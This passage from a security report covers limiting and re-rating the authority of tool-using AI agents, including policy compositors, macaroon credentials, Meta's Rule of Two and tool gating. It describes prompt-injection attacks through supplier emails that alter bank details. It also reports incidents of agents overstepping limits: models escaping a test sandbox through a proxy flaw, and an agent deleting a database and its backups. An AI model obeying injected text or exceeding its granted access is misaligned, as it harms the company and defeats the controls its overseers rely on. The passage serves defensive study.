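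For this agent, taint mode gives the results the company would want. The original agent passes unchanged. Its combined classification is Confidential, it has no outbound tool, and its session can last 24 hours, the shorter of the two lifetimes. When someone adds the email tool, the compositor refuses the new set in the third step because it combines Confidential data with an outbound tool.

An agent that only reads and answers emails passes the third step in both modes, because neither of its tools handles Confidential data. It fails the fourth step because the email policy sets boundary protection to Deny, the classification is Internal, and the email tool is outbound. Schneider and colleagues note that the email policy is incompatible with every other policy in their catalogue. As they describe the fourth step, the email tool would fail it even on its own, so a company that wanted to send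 email at all would have to loosen that policy.

### What the block rates measure

Schneider and colleagues ran the compositor on every pair and every group of three in a catalogue of 32 tools. Several tools share a policy, so the catalogue has only 16 policies.

| Combinations | Number | Refused in clearance mode | Refused in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
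| Triples of policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| Pairs of tools | 496 | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Triples of tools | 4,960 | 90.7% | 47.4% |

These percentages follow from how many policies the catalogue has at each level. It has six Confidential policies, four Internal ones apart from email, three Public and two Restricted. Clearance mode admits a pair only if both policies have the same level, which gives 15 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 25 pairs. It refuses the other 95 of the 120 pairs, or 79.2%. Taint mode admits any two of the 12 internal-only policies (66 pairs) and any two of the three Public outbound policies (3 pairs). It refuses the remaining 51 pairs, or 42.5%.

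If the company gave all 12 internal-only policies the same classification, clearance mode would admit 69 pairs and its refusal rate would fall from 79.2% to 42.5%, even though the tools would be as dangerous as before. Schneider and colleagues say that the rates depend on how the catalogue distributes policies across levels.

The rates also don't measure how many attacks the compositor stops. The exercise involved no attacks, and a compositor that refused everything would score 100%. Measuring protection would require counting the compositor's mistakes on a set of combinations known to be harmful and on another known to be harmless. The table also counts each combination once, whether people need it every day or never.

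People do need some of the refused combinations. Twenty-two of the tools imitate those of a production coding agent. The catalogue labels that agent's file reader Confidential and its web search Public and outbound, so both modes refuse an agent that has both tools. Programmers often want an agent to look up documentation while it works on private code. A search query can carry some of that code to an outside company, so the refusal has some basis, but it would make the agent much less useful.

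Schneider and colleagues argue that wrongly allowing a combination is worse than wrongly refusing one. When the compositor refuses a legitimate combination, users complain and someone can refine the policy, but nobody can recall leaked data. This is a good reason to start with strict policies, although a company that receives constant complaints may loosen them too far.

They also suggest splitting long workflows into smaller sets of tools, each with its own check. But a split workflow can leak data even when every set passes its check. For example, one agent might read the ledger and pass a summary to a second agent, which has only an outbound web tool. Franco and Gershenson point out that when the parts of a harmful program run in different agents, monitoring one agent doesn't reveal the whole program. DSCC can prevent the leak if the company sets C₀, the second agent's starting classification,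 to Confidential, because the compositor then blocks the web tool. But if nobody knows the classification of the incoming data, C₀ defaults to Public, and the summary can leave the company.

### Does a reviewer need to examine only the new tool?

Assessing a new tool by itself isn't enough, as Schneider and colleagues' own example of three network zones shows. Yet they conclude from monotonicity that a reviewer "need only assess whether the new tool's contribution is acceptable". If that were right, reassessing an agent whenever its tools change would take much less work.

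| | Permitted zones | Zones left for the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| First tool | A, B | A, B |
| Second tool | B, C | B |
| Third tool | A, C | None |

The first two tools leave only zone B, where the third tool can't run. Checking the third tool alone, or against each of the others separately, would miss this conflict because it has two permitted zones and shares a zone with each of the other tools. A reviewer who has the combined result for the existing tools can see the conflict immediately, so the claim would be more accurate if it required the reviewer to check the new tool against that stored result.

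In taint mode, the fourth step as Schneider and colleagues describe it can refuse three tools after passing every pair, although they say only the zone rule can do this. The compositor refuses a combination that has an outbound tool, Internal data and a control set to Deny. Suppose an outbound form tool handles Public data and sets boundary protection to Restrict. A planning tool handles Internal data and sends nothing out. A formatting tool handles Public data, sends nothing out, and sets boundary protection to Deny. Every pair passes because the form and planning tools have no control set to Deny, the form and formatting tools handle only Public data, and the planning and formatting tools send nothing out. All three together meet every condition, so the compositor refuses them. This doesn't happen in the published catalogue, where every outbound policy sets boundary protection to Deny.

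Even the stored result is not enough for a reviewer, because it keeps the combined controls, classification, prohibition, zones and lifetime but not the flow direction. It therefore doesn't show whether an earlier tool is outbound. For example, suppose two agents are in taint mode. One has only a web client that handles Public data, and the other has only a form checker with the same policy except that it is internal-only. Their stored results are identical, but if someone adds the ledger lookup to each, the compositor should refuse the first agent and admit the second. A reviewer who had only the stored result and the ledger's policy couldn't get both decisions right.

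The compositor could easily fix this by storing one more yes-or-no value, which becomes yes when any tool is outbound and stays yes afterwards. The first step would need a similar value for whether any policy explicitly permits the public internet. Both values would preserve monotonicity. The compositor can do without them, because it can recheck the policies of all the tools whenever the set changes, but a person who reviews only the addition needs them.

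Stricter rules also don't mean that the agent has become less dangerous. Suppose an agent that already has a tool for reading the ledger gains one that edits supplier records. Both tools are Confidential and internal-only, so the combined policy might not change, yet the agent can now change the account into which the company pays a supplier.

### Secrecy without trust

The edited bank account is an example of a more general weakness. DSCC's classification and flow labels describe how secret data is and where it may go, but nothing in the policy records whether the agent should trust the content it reads. If the invoice agent had the record-editing tool, an attacker could email it hidden instructions to replace a supplier's account number, and the company would pay the attacker instead. Taint mode would admit this combination of tools because no Confidential data goes to an outbound tool.

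Kellogg's two colours would catch this danger, which DSCC misses, because the mailbox reader is red and the editing tool is blue. But they miss the agent with only the ledger lookup and the email tool, which DSCC refuses.

Information-flow control, a method of tracking data through a program, can cover both. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a scheme that labels each piece of data as public or secret, for confidentiality, and as trusted or untrusted, for integrity. A supplier's email might be untrusted and secret, while the company's published address is trusted and public. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line shell for agents, uses the same kinds of label and checks each tool call before it runs. A company can choose a policy that lets secret data go to an unauthorised reader only if no attacker could have influenced the decision to send it. That would stop a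 supplier from stealing the ledger by email, but it wouldn't stop the agent from sending it to the wrong person by mistake.

Both designs attach labels to data as the agent works. A company could make a rougher check in advance by adding two yes-or-no fields to each DSCC policy, one for untrusted content and one for critical actions. The compositor would refuse any set of tools that together had a yes in both fields. Adding a tool could still make the combined policy stricter but never looser.

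### Wrong and missing labels

The result is only as reliable as the labels. Suppose the operator of the email server wrongly labels `send_message` internal-only. In taint mode, the compositor would find no outbound tool and would admit `send_message` alongside the mailbox reader and the ledger, which would let the agent email the ledger to a supplier. Clearance mode would still refuse the set if the email tool remained classified as Internal, but only because of that classification.

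The published catalogue's label for the tool that runs shell commands could be wrong in the same way. The catalogue labels it internal-only, which is correct if the shell has no network access, but a shell on a connected machine can upload a file with one command. Taint mode would let an agent combine such a tool with the ledger lookup.

Missing entries are also risky, because DSCC treats them leniently. A control that a policy doesn't mention has no value, a policy without zones permits every zone, and the default lifetime is 48 hours. In the catalogue, the compositor rejects the combination of the planning and email tools only because the email policy sets boundary protection to Deny. If the developer left out that entry, the pair would pass in both modes. MCP, by contrast, treats missing tool annotations strictly.

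Schneider and colleagues want tool developers, who know their tools best, to write the policies, and a central security team to set minimum classifications and audit the results. They acknowledge that developers have an incentive to choose the most permissive policy that lets their tool run. This arrangement suits tools that a company builds itself, but an outside operator doesn't answer to the company's security team and may not know how sensitive the company considers its ledger.

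MCP has no standard fields for a DSCC policy, so a tool that the host discovers at runtime normally comes without one. The compositor can check a new combination without human help, but someone must first choose the new tool's labels, and the host must withhold the tool from the agent until then.

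## How can an agent's authority be limited before its tools are known?

A company can also choose an agent's tier first and allow the agent to attach only tools that fit the tier. The assessor then judges an *authority ceiling*, a limit fixed in advance on what the agent may do, whichever tools it attaches. The invoice agent's ceiling might let it read the mailbox and the ledger but send nothing outside the company. If an email tool appears next month, the tier stays correct because the agent either can't attach the tool or can't use it to send anything outside the company. Some laws similarly let a developer get planned changes approved in advance.

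The assessor scores the agent as if it already did everything the ceiling permits. This is worst-case scoring, but the ceiling limits the worst case enough that an agent can still score below the high tier. The TrustX rubric can supply a first draft of the ceiling. Because a single score of 3 makes an agent high risk, the ceiling for a medium-risk agent must prohibit everything described in the score-3 column. The agent may not execute transactions, keep long-term memory, reach third-party systems, handle regulated data or do anything irreversible.

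### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro's computer security paper *Paradigm Regained* defines a program's *permissions* as the actions it may perform on objects it can access directly. Its *authority* also includes the effects it can cause indirectly, through other programs it is allowed to interact with. In the paper's example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice is allowed to send Bob messages and sends him copies of the file, Bob has the authority to read it without having permission. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms.

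Bob's authority depends on what Alice does, so nobody can work it out exactly from a table of permissions. Miller and Shapiro point out that the table still gives an upper limit, which an analyst can find by following every permitted connection and assuming that each program passes on everything it can. The answer to "could Bob ever read this file?" is then either a reliable "no" or a "maybe", and only the reliable "no" is needed to set a ceiling. If no chain of permitted connections leads from the invoice agent to the bank, the agent can't make a payment. If it can send messages to another agent that makes payments, the answer is "maybe", even though the invoice agent has no payment tool.

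A tool's design affects how much authority it needs. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` receives two names and opens the files itself, so it needs the power to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`, which could do its job with access to only those two files. An email tool with a recipient field resembles `cp` because it must be able to write to any address the model might choose, whereas a tool whose server always fills in the clerk's address needs access only to that address.

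### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The company's compiler had permission to write to its own directory so that it could save usage statistics, but that directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the records.

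The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler ran with both its own permissions and the user's, and had no way to tell the operating system which to use for each file. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two sets, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy instead proposes *capabilities*, which are unforgeable references that each identify an object and authorise its use. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have had none to give. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control and are not just another way of storing the same permissions.

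Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, call language-model agents confused deputies "by construction". An invoice agent, for example, uses the company's ledger credential while it reads text from suppliers. If a supplier's email contains hidden instructions to look up a rival's prices and the agent follows them, the ledger returns the prices because the credential is valid. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns security teams that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised. The invoice agent would be safer with a credential that covers only the order it is checking.

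### Following one credential as it narrows

MCP uses OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access to online services. As *AIP* (2026) points out, the holder of an OAuth token can't narrow the permissions it grants, so every reduction requires a request to the server that issues tokens. In *Macaroons* (2014), Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed a credential whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer, but nobody can widen.

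A *macaroon* consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. The invoice agent's ledger credential could work like this:

1. The ledger service keeps a secret key K. It creates the identifier "ledger-81", computes s₀ = HMAC(K, "ledger-81") and gives both to the host. This macaroon opens the whole ledger.
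2. The host adds the caveat "table = orders" and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "table = orders"), using the old signature as the key.
3. It adds "operation = read" and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read").
4. An invoice arrives for order 4417. The host adds "order = 4417" and "time < 15:00", which produce s₃ and s₄. It gives the lookup tool the identifier, the four caveats and s₄, but none of the earlier signatures.
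5. The tool sends the macaroon with its request. The ledger service recomputes the chain from K, confirms that it ends in s₄, and checks every caveat against the request.

If the agent removes "operation = read", the service's chain no longer ends in s₄. To sign a shorter list, the agent would need an earlier signature, which it can't recover. It can add "order = 9000", but the service requires every caveat to hold, and no request is for both orders.

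But the order number comes from the supplier's email, so a dishonest supplier could write a rival's order number on the invoice. The host should therefore add another caveat limiting the lookup to orders placed with the verified sender. The credential enforces whatever conditions the host writes, so an attacker who can influence those conditions can still misuse it.

Macaroons can also require proof from another service, for example that the clerk is logged in. But a macaroon works for anyone who holds it, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires. Birgisson and colleagues note that macaroons take so little computation that they can be issued to last only seconds. Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires the secret key. The host still holds the broader macaroon from step 1, and an agent that can read the host's files might find it, much as the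 PocketOS agent found a stray token.

### Six kinds of limit

The company has to decide what to limit and which system will enforce each limit. Instructions to the model are a poor way to enforce them. AWS lists relying on the agent's own reasoning to enforce limits as a common failure. In an internal Microsoft test, more than a quarter of adversarial prompts led to a policy violation when the model had only written safety rules to follow. Microsoft also notes that MCP has no built-in policy check before a call runs, and offers a toolkit that adds one. AWS recommends a gateway that refuses every call unless a policy permits it, and that checks the arguments as well as the tool.

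The company should also set the limits before the agent reads anything an attacker might have written. Under *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for agents, an agent can get the second-highest rating for handling untrusted input only if, after it reads such input, its consequential actions need approval or come from a list fixed beforehand.

| Limit | Where to enforce it | What can get past it |
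|---|---|---|
| Data the agent may reach | The system that holds the data, through the credential | Copies stored elsewhere, or a stray credential |
| Destinations it may send to | A network proxy, plus a check on recipients | A flaw in the proxy, or a permitted destination that forwards data |
| Classes of action | The credential, or a separate permission for each function | A permitted action with harmful arguments |
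| Money or volume | The service that acts, with a running total | Many small amounts, if nothing adds them up |
| Duration | An expiry time in the credential | Damage done before it expires |
| Delegation to other agents | The connections between agents, and a limit on hand-overs | Text that influences another agent |

The first limit works best when the data system enforces it, because that system receives every request, including those from tools the host has no information about. Limits on destinations usually depend on a proxy, a program through which all outgoing traffic must pass, and they can fail if the proxy has a flaw. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) mentions that OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 through a flaw in the proxy that was their only way out.

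Alhindi therefore enforces limits with seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers have proved mathematically that programs can't exceed the capabilities they hold in certain configurations, but Alhindi's prototype doesn't use one of those. The prototype was tested on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. The agent carried out 48% of attacks when it had access to every function and 7% when it had only the functions its task needed. The kernel refused all 2,095 calls to functions the agent didn't have access to.

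The remaining attacks used only permitted functions. About half of them paid the attacker through `send_money`, which the agent needed for paying a bill. Limits on classes of action therefore need to be combined with limits on arguments, such as a list of approved payees.

The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the 48% probably overstates how often current models obey such attacks. Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that tried everything the attacker wanted. The kernel stopped 181 of the script's 248 attacks (73%), a result that doesn't depend on how well a model resists hidden instructions. It suggests that more than a quarter of these attacks need only the task's own functions.

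Limits on money and volume need a running total. A caveat such as "amount ≤ £1,000" applies to each payment separately, so the five payments of £900 described earlier would all pass. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026), a system for passing macaroons between agents, lets a company cap how many service calls a central server approves for one user request. The cap works because every service checks with the central server before it acts. The count restarts with each user request, so a daily limit would need a total across all requests. AWS warns that if limits on the number of calls are treated only as a way to save money, an agent stuck in a loop can run long enough to affect other systems.

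An expiry time limits how long a stolen credential is useful, but it does little to prevent damage from a fast mistake. The PocketOS agent deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds, so a one-hour limit on its credential would not have helped.

When one agent hands work to another, it should hand over less authority than it has. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), agents can request a narrower OAuth token from a central server or narrow a credential such as a macaroon themselves. Veski and colleagues chose macaroons, which made each delegation about 30 times faster than exchanging OAuth tokens. They also added an optional counter that limits how many agents a task can pass through. Controls on delegation are fairly common. *AgentStripes* rated them 2 or higher in 15 of 25 code repositories, and rated runtime policies 2 or higher in 18 of 30.

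### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple way to choose a ceiling. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, for example by a person who approves its actions. The rule builds on the lethal trifecta but covers more than data theft, because C includes any change the agent can make. The invoice agent already has A and B, so its ceiling should exclude C. Meta allows some flexibility, so an email assistant with A and B may still send messages if the recipients are trusted or a person has checked the draft.

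Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule, partly because researchers had just shown how badly other defences could fail. A team that included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting its methods to each one. It got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most had found attack success rates near zero. Models have improved since, but a rule that removes an ability from an agent doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks.

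Willison objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent with A and C can cause harm without access to private data, for example by following instructions on a web page to delete files.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, including those that hold no private data. An agent without B may change things freely, but only where the changes don't matter, such as in a sandbox. Under this reading, an agent that can delete important files also has B, and the rule already forbids it from running unsupervised. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

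The reply answers the example about deleted files, but it makes the rule depend heavily on which systems count as sensitive. A public website might seem harmless, but someone could use it to post a false bank account number. When an agent discovers a tool at runtime, the tool's definition may not name the system that the tool changes. Meta suggests that tools could declare which of the three properties they involve, but those declarations would come from the same operators who write tool annotations.

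Agents with B and C but no untrusted input can also cause serious harm by accident, for example by deleting a production database. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to other security measures. The rule is a good test of whether an agent needs supervision, but passing it isn't enough to put an agent in a low tier.

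### Showing only the tools a task needs

A ceiling has to cover every task the agent might do, but most tasks need much less. Iyer and Babu propose *Risk-Aware Causal Gating*, which changes the set of tools the model can see and call at each step. Each tool has a contract that lists what must be true before the agent uses it, what it produces, its risk level and any authorisation it requires. Sending an email, for example, requires the fact `recipient_confirmed`. The host then follows four steps:

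1. It searches for the cheapest sequence of tools that leads to the goal. Each tool costs 1 plus λ times its risk, which is 0 for low, 1 for medium and 4 for high. The company chooses λ.
2. It takes the next tool in that sequence.
3. It hides the tool if it has medium or high risk and its authorisation is missing.
4. If no tool is left, it shows one that can obtain the authorisation, such as a request for confirmation. If there isn't one, it stops and asks for help.

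The value of λ determines how much longer a route the search will accept to avoid a risky tool. Suppose the agent can reach its goal with one high-risk tool or four low-risk ones, and the search picks the route with the lower score. The low-risk route scores 4. If λ is 0.5, the high-risk route scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the search chooses it, and the task may stall when the third step hides the tool. If λ is 2, the high-risk route scores 9, so the search chooses the low-risk one. In the experiments, half of the tasks that needed authorisation failed when λ was 0.5, and none failed when it was 2.

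Iyer and Babu compared several ways of choosing which of about 100 tools to show an agent. Their simulated agent obeyed every hidden instruction if the required tool was available.

| Tools the agent can see | Risky tools per step | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26.00 | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Any tool that could run now | 1.51 | 75% |
| Only the next tool needed | 0.20 | 25% |
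| Only the next tool needed, if authorised (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0% |

Showing only the next tool needed accounted for almost all of the reduction in visible tools. The authorisation check hid few further tools, but it stopped the remaining attacks. Attacks fell from 25% to zero on each of seven commercial and open models, and all seven completed every task that needed authorisation.

These figures show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how well it would resist independent attackers. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, risk levels and attacks themselves, and the 25% is the share of tasks in which they had included a dangerous shortcut. They haven't yet tested the method on a benchmark that someone else wrote.

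The method also depends on where authorisations come from. When hidden instructions could forge them, attacks again succeeded 25% of the time. Some of the benchmark's rules would also be too permissive for the invoice agent, since reading an email counts as confirming its recipient and even as approving its deletion. Iyer and Babu assume the confirmation comes from verified information about the message, such as who sent it. But a verified supplier can still be dishonest, and verifying the address doesn't show that the supplier should receive ledger data.

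Veski and colleagues choose permissions from the user's request before any agent starts work. A small language model compares the request with descriptions of every available permission and selects up to ten close matches, which become caveats in a macaroon. In a test with 1,217 permissions, their better version selected every permission the request needed in 90.9% of cases and none of them in 2.1%. About three-quarters of the permissions it granted, roughly six per request, were unnecessary, but agents given all of the user's permissions would have had far more unnecessary ones.

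For tools absent from the training data, the share of requests with every necessary permission fell to 83.5%, and complete misses rose to 6.2%. A second dataset showed no such fall in that share, but complete misses rose there too. Veski and colleagues assume that services stay stable and suggest retraining the model when new ones arrive, which is awkward for an agent that finds tools while it works.

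### A ceiling for the invoice agent

The company can now write a ceiling that keeps the invoice agent in the medium tier.

| Limit | What the agent may do | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Read the accounts mailbox and the order records | The mail system and the ledger |
| Destinations | Send data only to company systems and the clerk's screen, as plain text | Network rules and the host |
| Actions | Read and calculate | Credentials that can't write or send |
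| Money and volume | Spend nothing, and make at most 200 ledger lookups a day | No payment credential, and a counter in the ledger service |
| Duration | Use each credential for one hour | The mail system and the ledger |
| Delegation | Pass no work to other agents | The host |

The agent's current mailbox credential allows sending, so the company must first replace it with a read-only one. The mail system would then refuse `send_message` even if the host attached it by mistake. The main advantage over labels is that credentials and network rules limit what a new tool can do on the company's systems even if nobody has labelled it or its operator has lied about it.

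Suppose the agent finds a currency converter that takes an amount and two currency codes. If the converter runs inside the company and uses exchange rates the company downloads daily, it fits the ceiling and the agent's tier stays the same. If another company runs it, each call would send an amount outside the organisation, so the network rules block it. Even a simple calculation needs this restriction because the amount could be a rival supplier's price, and an agent following hidden instructions could send one with each call. The agent would also reach a third-party system, which scores 3 on the TrustX rubric. The company can avoid the problem by running its own converter.

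The email sender fails the limits on destinations and actions because it can write to anyone. A narrower version that always writes to the clerk would meet the limit on destinations but not the limit on actions. The company could widen the ceiling to allow messages to the clerk. The agent would then score 2 for action authority, and probably no more than 2 for reversibility, so it could remain medium risk. An assessor who had anticipated the need for these messages could have allowed them from the start.

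The payment tool fails the limits on actions and money. Allowing payments of up to £1,000 wouldn't help, because any agent that executes transactions scores a 3 on the rubric. With the tool, the agent would also have all three properties in the Rule of Two. If the company wants the agent to pay suppliers, it first has to assess the agent for the high tier and put that tier's safeguards in place.

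### What a ceiling costs

The clearest drawback of limiting an agent's authority is that the agent becomes less useful. When it was not under attack, the agent in Alhindi's experiment completed 68% of tasks with every function available and 58% with only the functions each task needed. There were just 37 tasks, so the difference could be due to chance. Some failures may have happened because the model could still see the forbidden functions and tried to call them, and hiding those functions might avoid this. The invoice agent loses more usefulness under its ceiling, which rules out every tool that needs to send data to an outside server. Much of the appeal of discovering tools at runtime is being able to use services that other organisations run.

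A company that wants to avoid this drawback may set the ceiling too high. Alhindi gave the agent only the functions in the benchmark's own solution to each task, and concedes that someone who didn't know the task would probably grant more. A company setting a ceiling is in that position, because it doesn't yet know the tasks or the tools. With a ceiling, the same agent's attack rate would therefore probably be higher than 7%.

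If a ceiling is widened later, the assessor also has to score the whole ceiling again, not just check the new tool, because a new permission can make an agent's old tools dangerous. Hardy notes that the compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct when written, but became dangerous when the company gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory, although nobody had changed that code.

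A general-purpose tool such as a command line lets an agent use all the authority its ceiling allows. The tier is still valid if credentials and a sandbox enforce the ceiling, because the assessor has already assumed that the agent will use everything the ceiling permits. But a host that enforces the ceiling by approving tools one at a time would register only a single permitted tool and might miss most of what the agent does with it.

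Limits on a single session can also fail across several. The Rule of Two applies within a session, so an agent could read a supplier's email in one session and save a note, then read the note in another session where it can make payments. If the company treats its own files as trusted, both sessions comply with the rule, but the supplier's words have reached an agent that can spend money. Checking each call separately doesn't solve this. As of April 2026, Microsoft's toolkit did not yet connect sequences of permitted calls that might be harmful together.

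The same gap exists between agents, which can each obey the Rule of Two but break it once they are connected. Alhindi built five agents to handle invoices. One reads suppliers' emails, another checks invoices, a third approves payments, a fourth sends the payments and a coordinator divides the work. Each obeys the rule on its own. The email agent, for example, reads untrusted text but has no private data and can't change anything. A program traced where text could pass between the agents and found that both untrusted text and private data could reach each of the other four, all of which can change something.

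To test this, Alhindi sent the team an email with a genuine invoice and a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details. The instruction reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the details in 7 of them. No money went to the attacker, because the agents had approved the invoice with the old account number, but the next payment would have gone to the new one. The email agent had no permission to change bank details, yet anyone who emailed it had a chance of changing them through the coordinator.

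Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that has no language model and extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the instruction never reached an agent. The company could protect its invoice agent the same way if the clerk's checks need only those fields.

The analysis of the team relied on a complete list of agents, tools and connections that couldn't change after the system started. Alhindi acknowledges that if agents could create other agents at runtime, the analysis would have to follow the system as it changed.

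## How can an agent be re-classified while it is running?

A ceiling limits the worst an agent can do, but the agent's risk can still change within that limit while it runs. The invoice agent with an email tool can do little harm before it reads the ledger and much more afterwards. *Re-classification* means changing an agent's tier, or the safeguards that follow from it, after the first assessment. A host that re-classifies the agent between calls can allow an email sent before the agent reads the ledger and block one sent after, whereas a host using a fixed tier would treat both the same.

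### The agent, the session and the call

A company can re-rate the agent as a whole, its current session or a single call. Each rating changes different safeguards.

| What is rated | Who rates it | What changes | How fast | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent (its tier of record) | An assessor | Outside validation, monitoring, reports | Days or weeks | Until the next assessment |
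| The session | The host, by fixed rules | The tools and credentials the agent can use | Before the next call | Until the session ends |
| The call | The host, by rules or a risk score | Whether the call runs, waits or fails | Usually milliseconds | One call |

When the email tool becomes available, the invoice agent's recorded risk tier rises to high and stays there, even on days with little activity. Reading the ledger raises the risk rating for only that session.

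*Recursive Governance* keeps an agent's tier separate from quarantine, which cuts an agent off only when a failure elsewhere in the system reaches it. If a high tier meant quarantine, no high-risk agent could work. However, under the framework's formula, an agent's tier would often stay the same when its tools change. The score is 0.6 × impact × autonomy, plus 0.4 × a tool score capped at 20. Tools can therefore add at most 8 points, and the middle tier starts at 15.2. The cap keeps 60 harmless reading tools from making an agent look dangerous. But if the invoice agent had an impact of 4 and an autonomy of 2, its score could reach only 0.6 × 8 + 8 = 12.8, even with the highest tool score. Adding the email tool would leave it in the lowest tier unless an assessor also raised its impact score.

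Surapani and colleagues list the factors that a risk score for a single call should reflect: the type of action, the sensitivity of what it touches, any influence from untrusted text, the chain of delegation behind it, and departures from usual behaviour. They add that a score must not replace fixed prohibitions. For example, a low score shouldn't override a policy against sending personal data outside without approval. *AIRGuard* (2026) similarly allows a risk label to tighten enforcement, but not to permit anything that the task or policy didn't already cover. It labels each sensitive call as low, ambiguous or high risk, and the label determines whether the call runs normally, goes to the user, or runs only in a sandbox or not at all.

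### What should trigger a new rating?

| Trigger | How the host can detect it | What to re-rate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attaches or alters a tool | Compare the tool list with stored fingerprints | The agent |
| The agent reads sensitive data | Check the data's label, or search for patterns such as account numbers | The session |
| The agent reads untrusted content | Check where the content came from | The session |
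| The agent reaches a limit | Keep a running count | The call or the session |
| The agent behaves unusually | Compare the run with past runs | The session, and the agent if it recurs |

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds changes to the model, its instructions and its memory as reasons to reassess an agent. It also points out that an agent's authority can become inappropriate when nothing about the agent has changed, for example because a security control has failed. Anthropic's misconfigured test environment was an example. A host can't detect such a failure from the agent's calls, so the company has to test the controls directly.

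Unusual behaviour is the hardest trigger to act on in time. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) proposes a detector that establishes each system's normal pattern and raises an alert when the system departs from it. *MI9* (2025) would re-evaluate an agent's permissions when its goals or risk shift significantly. Both rely on records of the agent's actions, and a pattern takes several actions to emerge. The PocketOS agent finished its deletions in nine seconds, so a later alert could not have prevented them.

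A cached tool list can also delay detection of changes. If the cached copy lacks a new tool, little harm follows, because the host doesn't offer the model a tool it hasn't listed. It is more dangerous for an operator to alter a tool without renaming it, because the host keeps the old definition and rating while the server runs the new code. Under the Model Context Protocol's caching rules, a change notice cancels the cached copy at once, but without a notice the host checks the copy's age only when it next needs the list. With a five-minute lifetime, an alteration could go undetected for more than five minutes during a long task. Long lists arrive in pages, and if the tools change between pages, the combined list may have gaps or duplicates. A cautious host would fetch the whole list again at the start of each session and before any call that could do serious damage.

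### From trigger to decision

The designs below differ in their rules but follow roughly the same loop:

1. **Detect.** Before a call runs, the host identifies the tool, the data it would touch and where the data would go.
2. **Re-rate.** It combines this with the session's existing marks. For sensitivity, it usually keeps the highest level so far.
3. **Adjust permissions.** It might hide some tools, swap a credential for a narrower one, or refuse a class of calls.
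4. **Record.** It writes down the old rating, the new one, the cause and the decision.
5. **Continue or stop.** It runs the call, holds it, refuses it or ends the session.

The host also has to check the result when it comes back, since a file may be more sensitive than you would expect from its name. If it is, the host should raise the rating before passing the result to the model. If the agent requests a ledger lookup and an email at the same time, and the host checks both against the old rating, it will allow the email even if the lookup would have raised the rating. Handling the calls one at a time avoids this but is slower.

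### Who keeps track of the session?

MCP no longer has sessions, so the host or a gateway that all tool calls pass through must keep these marks. Sessions were poorly suited to storing them anyway, because a session rarely matched a conversation, as *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) explains. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one from launch until exit. A gateway that stored marks by session identifier would have lost the ledger mark before the next call in ChatGPT. In a desktop application, it would have applied one conversation's marks to all the others.

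The host now has to create its own identifier for each task and attach it to every call. Model Context Protocol documents a standard way to carry trace identifiers, which engineers use to link records of one operation across several systems. A gateway could use these identifiers to group calls. The host must set the identifier itself, because an agent that could choose a new one could lose the marks recorded under the old one.

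Since July, requests over the network also carry the tool's name in a header. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), this lets gateways authorise calls without reading the rest of the request. A gateway can use the name to refuse every `send_message` call, but to check the recipient it must read the request body, unless the server has arranged for that argument to appear in a header too.

Servers that need to keep information between calls now return a *handle*, an identifier such as a shopping-basket number that the model includes in later calls. Alexander recommends handles partly because they work across conversations, but this is a weakness for re-rating. One session could put ledger data into a draft email and pass the draft's handle to a new session, which could send the email because it would have no ledger mark. The host needs to store the mark with the handle and apply it to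 any session that uses that handle.

### DSCC's session taint

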